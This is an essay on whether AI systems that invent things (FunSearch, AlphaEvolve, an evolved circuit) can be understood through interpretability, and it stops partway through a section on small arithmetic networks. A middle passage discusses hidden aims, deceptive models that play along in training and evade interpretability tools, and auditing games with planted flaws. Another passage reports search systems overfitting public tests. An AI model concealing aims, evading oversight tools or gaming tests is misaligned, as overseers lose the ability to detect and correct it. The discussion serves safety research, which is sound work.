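# Whether inventive AI systems can be understood from their internals

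## What counts as an invention by an AI, and what there is to understand

Interpretability is the study of how the internals of a neural network produce its behaviour. A neural network is a program that computes its outputs using a very large collection of numbers. Programmers write the procedure that adjusts these numbers until the network does well on its training data, but nobody chooses the numbers directly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". A network's developers can look up every number inside it and still not know how it performs a given task.

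That gap matters more when no person knew how to do the task. People argued about whether machines could do such tasks well before any machine had. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, an early design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", as The Conversation recounts in a short history of machine invention. Results since then support Turing. An evolutionary program designed an antenna that looked like a bent paperclip and flew on NASA's ST5 spacecraft. By December 2026 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, had produced new mathematical constructions and working hardware. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has helped mathematicians solve Erdős problems, which the mathematician Paul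 Erdős posed, and lists quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimised ones. It also lists a circuit for Google's AI chips that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon.

### What makes something an invention

An invention is a solution that is new to people, that works, and that the system could not have copied from its training data. Testing whether a solution works is often easy, since an engineer can measure an antenna and a computer can run a program. Checking whether it is new requires searching what people have already published. Ruling out copying is hardest, because the training text of a large language model covers much of the public internet and nobody can search all of it for paraphrases.

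FunSearch, the DeepMind system that preceded AlphaEvolve, is a fairly straightforward case because it worked on open problems with a published best result. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that beating such a record is a clear sign that the system did not retrieve the answer, since there was nothing that good to retrieve. The argument is sound, but it applies only to problems whose solutions have a score. It doesn't cover new concepts or new styles of proof, which have no record to beat.

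The Conversation provides a good example of novelty by itself. Its writers asked a chatbot, Jurassic-1, for a patent idea, and it described a rubber glove with a fractal grip. No patent in the US database contained both "glove" and "fractal", so the glove may be new and is probably not a copy. But nobody has made one, and it is not yet an invention.

A new combination of known ideas counts as an invention if it works. A stricter rule would disqualify most of what people have invented, and Turing also pointed out that nobody can be certain their own original work was more than "the growth of the seed planted" by teaching. But recombination does change how much there is to explain, and retuning an old idea changes it even more. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected full records of 121 runs of AlphaEvolve-like systems to find out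 what rising scores consist of. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, kept each program's structure fixed, and tuned only its numerical constants, with 24 trials per program. Where they could compare the result with the best score of the whole run, tuning alone matched or beat it for 13 of 15 programs. This suggests that much of the late progress on these tasks came from adjusting constants in structures that already existed.

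The same study found cases that do not meet the definition. On programming-contest problems, two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, meaning that their programs improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones. One of these programs gained rating points on the public tests but then lost 1,610 on the hidden tests. An improvement on the public tests alone is therefore not evidence that a solution works.

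A solution found by brute-force search would still be an invention, even if it gave no one any insight, because the definition concerns only the solution and where it came from. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the best way to multiply two 4×4 matrices as an open problem. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* warns that scaled-up computing power might solve it while "yielding no mathematical insight". If that happened, there would be little to explain about how the machine found the solution.

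A rediscovery does not count as an invention under this definition, because people already had the solution. It can still be worth studying. If the system could not have copied the answer, it must have worked it out, and researchers who already know the answer have a much better idea of what to look for inside the system.

Whether a result is a rediscovery can depend on the exact assumptions behind it, as in matrix multiplication. The school method for 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual entries, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. A post on the MaplePrimes forum, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, points out that a 1970 method by Waksman needs only 46. Waksman's method solves an easier problem,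 because it assumes that the entries commute, meaning that *ab* = *ba*. Ordinary numbers commute, but blocks of a larger matrix do not, and the main theoretical use of these methods is to apply them to blocks, then to blocks within blocks.

Davis (2025) also objected, in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for matrices of real numbers could be anywhere from 50 to 144. That objection is much weaker now that a 48-multiplication method with rational numbers exists. The result is new, but only for a precisely stated version of the problem.

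### Product, process and system

Someone who asks how an AI invented something could be asking about the product, the process or the system. The product is what the AI invented, such as a circuit, a proof or a program. The process is how the AI found that product in that particular run. The system is the AI itself, and understanding it means knowing how it behaves in general, including on problems it has not yet been given. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that research on computational creativity has mostly judged products. They argue that judging the process requires an explanation faithful to the original computation, because an explanation that only reproduces the output could be false at every step.

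Understanding one of these need not mean understanding the others. The classic demonstration is an experiment Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set the switches in a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip. Thompson began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each string into the real chip, fed the chip bursts of both tones, and scored the string by how far the average output voltage differed between them. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The program made the other 49 from parents it picked with a preference for high scores. It usually spliced parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 random bits in each new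 string. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

This process is clear, but the circuit it produced is harder to understand. The circuit used 32 cells and had no clock. Each cell reacted in under 5 nanoseconds, although the tones had periods of 0.1 and 1 millisecond. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson froze them at a constant value. He suspected that they influenced it through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When the same design ran in a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

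Later probing explained only part of how the circuit works. The investigators could detect no activity in the circuit while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, its output depends correctly on how long the pulse lasted. They never identified the physical effect responsible. Even so, their partial understanding of the circuit was enough to assure an engineer that it is very unlikely to drift slowly into erratic behaviour, because each high half-cycle of the input forces it back into one fixed logical state.

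FunSearch is the reverse case, in which an opaque system produced something readable. One of its problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in *n* dimensions, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, that has no three points in a line, where lines wrap around at the edges. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Its output was a short program that gives every point a priority. A simple procedure then adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The researchers read the program, saw that it compared positions counted from the front with positions counted from the back, and built the same set by hand.

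On a related problem, reading the code led directly to a better result. The researchers wanted a lower bound on the capacity of cap sets, which measures how fast their maximum size grows with dimension. If *c*ₙ is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the capacity is the least upper bound of *c*ₙ^(1/*n*). A program from FunSearch raised the known lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Its code treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three, which revealed a symmetry that the researchers had not asked for. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and reached 2.2202. The language model that had written the code remained opaque throughout, and nobody needed to look inside it.

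Understanding how one run produced its result is also different from understanding the system. Pelleriti and colleagues went back to 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the original program again, and the new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score by other means. The log of a run therefore records only one of the things the system might have done, and even a perfect account of it leaves the others unknown. This hardly matters to the buyer of a tone-detecting chip, who is interested in the product, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding which tasks to give the system next.

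### The vocabulary and tools of interpretability

Understanding the system from its internals has to start with the network's weights and activations. Weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the values the network computes on a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the values 3 and 4 computes the activation 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. A large model has billions of weights or more, and computes thousands of activations at each layer for each word it processes.

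A single activation rarely means much. A feature is a property of the input, or of the ongoing computation, that the network represents in its activations, usually as a pattern across many of them. For example, a language model that has written the code `max(a, b` has to represent that a bracket is still open in order to continue well, and "open bracket" would be a feature. Unlike weights, features can't be read directly from the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then look for.

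In this field, a circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one step or algorithm. It is unrelated to Thompson's kind of circuit, though both are hard to trace. In the bracket example, one part might detect the opening bracket, another might carry that information forward to the current position, and a third might raise the probability of a closing bracket.

Researchers have several ways to look for such things. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier (often just a weighted sum) that predicts a chosen property from the activations. For example, they could collect activations from thousands of code snippets, label each snippet by whether a bracket is open, train the probe on this data, and test it on new snippets. Researchers can only use a probe to look for a property they have already thought of.

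A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern in the dictionary, and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards accuracy and penalises the use of many patterns at once, so most of the *f* values are zero on any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a given entry is active. One entry might turn out to be active only between an opening bracket and its partner, although nobody had told the autoencoder about brackets. For inventions this is an attractive property, since the feature that matters may be one for which people have no name.

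Neither tool shows that the network uses what the researchers have found. A probe can detect information that plays no part in the output. To test whether the network uses it, researchers can make causal interventions, changing an activation while the network is running and watching what happens. If they erase the "open bracket" pattern and the model stops closing its brackets, the pattern was helping it close them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can observe a network exactly and intervene at any point, which no biologist can do with a brain.

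### Where the inventing happens

How much these tools could explain depends on where the invention happens. In the simplest case, it happens in a single pass, in which an input goes through the network's layers once to produce an output. Researchers at MIT identified the antibiotic halicin with a network that scored candidate molecules this way. People compiled the list of candidates and did the laboratory work, but the network's high ranking of halicin came from its weights and the activations of one pass, so a complete reading of the network would cover everything the machine contributed.

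Long written reasoning, by contrast, takes a language model many passes. Each pass produces one token, roughly a word, which becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a proof of 50,000 tokens takes 50,000 passes. Examining the model's internals during one pass explains why a certain token followed the text so far, but not how the argument got to that point, because many of the intermediate results are in the text. The software also usually picks each token partly at random, and a different early pick can lead to a different proof. Reading the text helps, but a model can also compute things in its activations that never appear in the text.

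An outer search loop spreads the invention still more widely. FunSearch kept a database of programs. At each step it drew two of them, put them into a prompt in order of score, and had a language model write the next version. An evaluator ran the new program, and FunSearch added it to the database if its output was valid. A search took on the order of a million samples from the model. AlphaEvolve has the same two main components, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the generator and the evaluator. However, it edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve now work on the same principle.

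In these systems the network supplies the variations, and the rest of the loop determines what happens to them. Of 140 FunSearch runs on the eight-dimensional problem, only four found the cap set of 512 points. All 140 used the same weights, so nobody could distinguish the four successes from the 136 failures by examining the weights alone. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of diverse programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and their results depended little on which model they used. But Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models, which suggests that a larger share of the inventing now happens inside the network.

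Sometimes the network contributes to an invention indirectly. AlphaEvolve developed a search algorithm, which then found the 48-multiplication method. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it similarly helped to design a better optimisation algorithm, which then produced an improved figure for the rate at which the number of operations needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size. Other systems change the network as they run. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the model's weights alone during a search, with TTT-Discover, which adapts them to the problem. An analysis of the network before a TTT-Discover run would therefore describe a different network from the one that finished it.

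The parts of a search loop outside the network are ordinary code, and they leave a record. Pelleriti and colleagues built a tool that restores a saved moment of a run, removes a piece of a program or swaps in another model, and runs the step again. This applies the logic of a causal intervention to the search instead of to the network's activations. Their records also showed that about 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, which could not be seen from the final scores.

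## What a reading of the internals would have to deliver

People might want to read the internals of an inventive system to learn the invention, to rule out a hidden aim behind it, or to predict what the system will do on problems nobody has posed yet. Each purpose requires more from the reading than the one before.

Suppose a network designs unusually strong bridges. To learn how, engineers need to find only the part of the network that carries the new idea. If they extract a design principle from it, they can test that principle by building something with it. If the principle works, it hardly matters that they misread the network in places.

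A hidden aim is a goal that a system pursues only in circumstances that its training and tests did not cover. The bridge designer might, for example, weaken any bridge that meets some rare condition. A thousand sound bridges would be weak evidence against such an aim, because a system that had it would also design sound bridges nearly all the time. Ruling it out requires showing that no part of the network, or combination of parts, implements the aim, and one overlooked part can make that conclusion false.

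Predicting the system's designs reliably requires knowing about any hidden aims, since an aim that changes the designs in rare circumstances would make the predictions wrong there. It also requires knowing where the system makes mistakes for other reasons. For example, a network with no hidden aim may still have learned a rule about steel that fails for a new alloy. A rough forecast, such as that the designs will be worse for unfamiliar materials, requires knowing much less.

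Nobody can predict exactly what a system will invent without already having the invention. Peter Park argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment, and that only coarse-grained models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions in new situations. This is plausible for detailed behaviour. But running the system gives no advance warning, and some of the situations that matter most are too dangerous to stage. In experiments by Pelleriti and colleagues, a model almost never wrote the same program twice, which suggests that even perfect understanding would let us predict only a range of likely outputs. It would be more realistic to predict the kinds of problem on which the system fails, or whether it would exploit a flaw in the scoring.

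### Matching answers and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. They call it explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too, meaning that the values it gives for each layer are close to the network's activations there, over a stated range of inputs. From here on, "faithful" on its own means explanatorily faithful.

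As a toy example, two programs might add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* in different ways. One keeps a running total, so for *n* = 4 it computes 1, 3, 6 and 10. The other multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result, so it computes 20 and then 10. Their answers agree for every *n*, so comparing answers cannot tell the programs apart, but changing an intermediate value can. Adding 2 to the running total partway through raises the first program's answer by 2, while adding 2 to the product raises the second program's answer by only 1.

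The difference can also show up on new inputs. Suppose both programs run on a machine that stores whole numbers up to 255 and starts again from 0 after that. They agree up to *n* = 15. At *n* = 16 the product is 272, which the machine stores as 16, so the second program returns 8 instead of 136. The running total stays correct up to *n* = 22. Someone who had tested the second program up to 15 and explained it as a running total would have been right on every test, but would have wrongly predicted 136 for the next number.

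The same ambiguity arises in real language models. A model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas may have memorised the answer or worked out the state first. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the company's researchers traced the steps inside a model. A "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin".

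Researchers also need grounds for labelling an activation "Texas" or "running total". Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry the information, the network must use it, and it must be possible to make the network err by planting the wrong value. In the running-total program, someone could replace the 6 with a 10 just before the last step, which adds 4. The program should then answer 14, and if it still answered 10, the label would be wrong.

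Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, which its learned structure determines. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggest that current methods cannot identify it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states in causal tests. This matters little to someone who wants to learn an invention, because any method that works is useful. But it is a serious problem for ruling out a hidden aim, because an innocent explanation and a less innocent one could both pass every test. The paper mentions the pragmatic option of requiring only that explanations help people predict or control the network. In the toy case, though, that standard would have accepted the wrong explanation for every input up to 15.

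### Which level to explain

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes, why that is the right thing to compute, and the logic of its strategy. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps. The two programs above are the same at the computational level, since both compute the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. They differ at the algorithmic level, though both could run on the same chip.

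People already know almost everything about the implementation level of neural networks, which consists of matrix multiplications on chips that people designed. With Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, investigators never fully explained the implementation level. For networks, people still lack explanations at the two upper levels. Faithfulness is a property of the algorithmic level, where Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations detailed enough to turn into running code.

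*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across its layers. A list of features would not do that. Researchers usually express such explanations as circuits, but there are other options. In the 1990s, some researchers studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one symbol at a time. They sorted the network's activations into states and described the network as a machine that moves between them.

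Anyone learning an invention needs the algorithmic level and will usually want the computational one as well, because knowing why a method works makes it easier to extend. For example, recognising a symmetry led the FunSearch researchers to a better bound. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) objects to working upwards from mechanisms at all, on the grounds that complex systems do not reduce easily to simple mechanisms and that scientists who study them turn to collective behaviour and statistical descriptions instead. That seems good advice for coarse predictions, but it helps much less with hidden aims, because statistics from ordinary conditions are weak evidence about behaviour in conditions that almost never occur.

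### How much of the performance an explanation covers

Researchers can measure how complete an explanation is by replacing the network, or one component of it, with the explanation and seeing how much of the performance survives. For a language model, the usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. Researchers write code that does what the explanation describes, put it in place of the component, and measure the loss again. For comparison, they also replace the component with something uninformative, such as its average output. The share of performance explained is then

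(*L*₀ − *L*ₑ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

where *L* is the loss of the intact model, *L*₀ the loss with the uninformative replacement, and *L*ₑ the loss with the explanation.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, gives an idea of typical scores. Nanda's best example was an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, in the language model GPT-2 Small. This head makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word. That description explained 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific one explained 30–40%. For induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the participants guessed that code that did only this would recover 10–20%.

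Even a much higher score could miss the important part. Suppose that guessing words from their overall frequency gives a loss of 7.0, last year's model has a loss of 2.1, and this year's model has a loss of 2.0. An explanation of this year's model that scores 98% recovers 4.9 of the 5.0 points between 7.0 and 2.0, which leaves a loss of 2.1, the same as last year's model. Everything new about this year's model could be in the missing 2%. Greenblatt's rough estimate was similarly that, with less than 98% explained, GPT-4 would drop to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

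Inventions make this worse, because the new part may be very small. If a proof is 50,000 tokens long and its one original idea takes up 100 of them, an explanation that covers only the routine steps still covers 99.8% of the text.

Nanda was not convinced that explanations need to reach 99%. He pointed out that replacing one component disturbs the others, so some of the lost performance may come from the test itself rather than a gap in the explanation. He also argued that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes mostly from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, not from being slightly better everywhere.

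If so, researchers can look at those places directly. The dialogue includes an example in which GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of coding problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. An explanation good enough to solve 40% would cover two thirds of the gap. The sceptics, however, expected this to be about as hard as explaining 98% of performance on ordinary web text. For an inventive system, the natural comparison would be with the best system that cannot make the invention. This seems a much better test than average performance.

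An explanation has to be simpler than the network as well as accurate, because an exact copy of the network would score 100% and explain nothing. Jason Gross proposes using proofs to measure how far an explanation compresses a model (AXRP, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025). But compression alone doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

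### Finding something and establishing that nothing else is there

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes an "auditing game" that Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI was using to test its methods. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Amodei reports a later version at Anthropic, in which one team planted a flaw in a language model and several other teams looked for it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

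These exercises test whether people can find a flaw they know is there. They don't show that people could establish that a sound model has no flaw. Meeting Amodei's goal for 2027, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", would not make this possible either, since a hidden aim could be among the problems it misses.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger builds this distinction into a ladder of goals in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He contrasts best-case transparency, which means understanding some chosen part of a model, with worst-case transparency, which means settling whether a property exists anywhere in it. Asking whether a particular neuron detects cats is a best-case question. Asking whether any neuron does is a worst-case one, and a "no" requires checking them all. Hubinger also separates ordinary models from deceptive ones, by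 which he means models that behave well in training because they understand the training process and are playing along. His ladder has eight rungs:

1. Understand the individual parts of a trained model. Hubinger considered this the most achievable goal and saw scale as the only new obstacle.
2. Understand how those parts develop during training. Researchers had already identified a phase of training in which language models form induction heads.
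3. Build tools that stay accurate when developers train a model on the tools' output. If developers train a model until the tools no longer show that it cares about gold coins, it should really have stopped caring. In 2022 Hubinger saw essentially no progress on this.
4. Settle whether a non-deceptive model has a given property anywhere, such as knowledge of a particular fact.
5. Explain what it was about training that gave a non-deceptive model such a property.
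6. Train models so that an unwanted property is reliably absent from every part of them, provided that they never become deceptive. With this, Hubinger would start to believe that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was within reach.
7. Detect deception as it develops, even when the model is trying to evade the tools.
8. Train the deception away and know that it has gone.

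Learning an invention requires only rung 1. Ruling out a hidden aim starts at rung 4, but rungs 4 and 5 depend on the assumption that the model is not deceptive, which can't be checked at those rungs. Checking it seems to require rung 7.

Hubinger expects rung 7 to be harder than rung 6 because the tools have to withstand a model that can plan, rather than gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts the weights in simple, local steps. Such a model might decide to behave well until something very strange happens, and it could follow that policy without knowing how the tools work. Hubinger concedes that gradient descent also has advantages, since it acts directly on the weights and training uses far more computing power than running the model.

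Developers may be able to avoid rung 7, but only if deception requires planning far ahead. They could then use the tools of rung 6 to stop a model from ever planning that way. However, Hubinger notes that a model that plans over short periods might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and so behave much like one that plans over long periods.

A complete explanation might not settle the matter either. The sceptical side of the 2023 dialogue imagines a huge program that reproduces the whole network, with understandable variables and pieces that are each clear by themselves. Those pieces might still interact in unforeseen ways that amount to a hidden plan. On this view, even very successful interpretability would probably not justify lowering the odds of a hidden plan more than tenfold. A tenfold reduction would lower a 20% suspicion to about 2.4%, which is useful but not a guarantee.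 Evidence that a model does have a hidden plan could be much stronger, because understanding the model might allow researchers to construct a situation in which it openly misbehaves.

The features that remain unread are likely to be the rarest or the hardest to interpret, which makes a partial explanation less reassuring than one based on a random sample. Suppose a hidden aim involved ten features, each recognisable by itself. Researchers who read a random half of all features would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tries. In practice, the chance of missing them is probably much higher. The unread part is also large. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

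The ladder does not include prediction. Someone could know that a model lacks a certain property, and even how it came to lack it, without knowing how well it will do on a new kind of problem.

### Learning from a network without deploying it

One proposal, which Olah calls microscope AI, is to build a network mainly so that people can learn from it. Hubinger describes the idea in his account of Olah's views. Developers would train a network to predict a large body of data but never let it act in the world. They would then use interpretability tools to study what it had learned, and people would apply that knowledge themselves. Olah uses Google Translate as an example. An ordinary user gets translations from it, whereas someone with interpretability tools would get access to all the knowledge of language inside it.

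This would make a hidden aim much less dangerous, because the network would have few ways to act on it. But Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive with systems that act for themselves. He thinks they might still be viable if the machine learning community changed direction. Hubinger adds that a group of developers with a strong lead might be able to rely on them for quite some time.

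Another limitation is that a microscope can show only what training has put into the weights, so it would probably miss an invention like FunSearch's cap set, which came from the search. It would work much better on a single-pass network like the one that identified halicin.

The main objection to microscope AI is that anyone's understanding of a useful network will always leave out something that matters. Olah accepts that a full explanation might be enormous. He imagines readable code as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but expects that people could understand it with enough effort. Large organisations do manage something similar. In a discussion under *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the researcher davidad points out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. However,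 that code, unlike a neural network, was written for other programmers to read.

davidad shares the worry about size and suggests two ways around it. One is to have a program prove properties of the entire network, including the parts that no person understands. The other is to keep only what people have fully understood, throw the rest away, and act on what remains. He thinks this could work for models of how the world behaves but not for policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. In Go, for example, the rules of the game are simple, but the best play goes far beyond anything people understand.

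Throwing away the rest is a sensible response to hidden aims, since an aim in the discarded part can no longer affect anything. It is risky for learning inventions, because the new idea may be in the discarded part too, especially if it involves concepts that people find hard to grasp. But the network's size doesn't rule out learning from it, since the FunSearch researchers could learn from a short program without understanding the model behind it. Size is a much stronger objection to ruling out a hidden aim, or predicting reliably, while the network stays in use.

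### Requirements for an explanation

The demands on an explanation of an inventive system add up as the purpose becomes more ambitious.

- To teach people the invention, the explanation must match the network's own steps closely enough for people to rebuild or extend the invention without the network.
- It must also cover what this system can do and weaker systems cannot. A high share of average performance is not enough.
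- To rule out a hidden aim, it must cover the whole network, including the ways in which the parts interact, and leave no remainder large enough to contain such an aim.
- The methods behind it must stay accurate when developers train a model on their results, and when a model tries to evade them.
- To predict behaviour on new problems, it must produce forecasts that people can check afterwards and that are better than forecasts from the system's past behaviour alone.
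- Those forecasts must take in the search loop and any other software around the network that helps to determine the result.

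## Small networks whose self-taught algorithms have been worked out

Researchers have come closest to meeting these requirements with very small networks. In the best case, they recovered an algorithm from the weights, wrote it as a formula, and showed that the formula performs at least as well as the network.

### Addition as rotation

The best case is modular addition, in which numbers start again after a fixed limit, as the hours do after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind large language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, so by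 then it must have learned a general method.

The method treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn of 360 plus 90. The remaining 90 degrees correspond to 3 o'clock, which is eight hours after 7.

The network stores each angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

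cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 7 and 8, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, so the answer is again 3. The network then gives every candidate answer a score of cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the candidate's angle. The score is highest, at 1, when *C* matches *A* + *B*.

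With 113 numbers on one circle, this would barely work, because the number next to the right answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places around one circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places around the others. These rates are frequencies, and the waves they produce are called Fourier components. An answer that is too high by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. But it scores −0.99 on the circle with 35 places per step, and only the right answer scores well on all five circles.

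Nanda and colleagues found the circles after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. They then tested the explanation by changing the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Replacing the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines cut the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Measured by the share of performance explained, the formula scores slightly over 100%, so what it leaves out seems to be noise.

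The explanation also accounted for the sudden improvement on unseen pairs. The researchers measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies and found that the rotation method had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The internals contained evidence of this ability before the test scores showed it, because memorised answers hid it until training removed them. However, the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

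### A second method for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, published later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues asked whether networks always find this method, which they called the clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the clock, but one whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally used a different method, which they called the pizza.

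The pizza method also puts numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two being added. On the 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network only has to work out which line is nearest, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The method suits a network with fixed attention because it requires absolute values, which such a network can easily compute, whereas the clock method requires multiplication.

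The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three.

This weakness helps tell the two methods apart, because if a network uses the pizza method, its score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, the clock formula's 75% could easily have looked like a good result for an imperfect explanation.

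These two methods cover only a minority of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain their algorithms. The details also vary with the type of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, far more than one-layer transformers use.

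### Three accounts of the same networks

Clock and pizza networks perform different computations. But in a dispute that began in 2023, researchers gave conflicting explanations of networks they had trained in the same way.

The task was group composition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. One shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, which the network has to output. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained how the network does this by extending the clock algorithm. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Such an assignment is called a representation, and the clock's rotations are one example. On this account, the network looks up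 the matrices of the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer.

The evidence looked strong. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The researchers could recover the product matrices from the activations almost exactly. Erasing the activations that carried the more important of the two products raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

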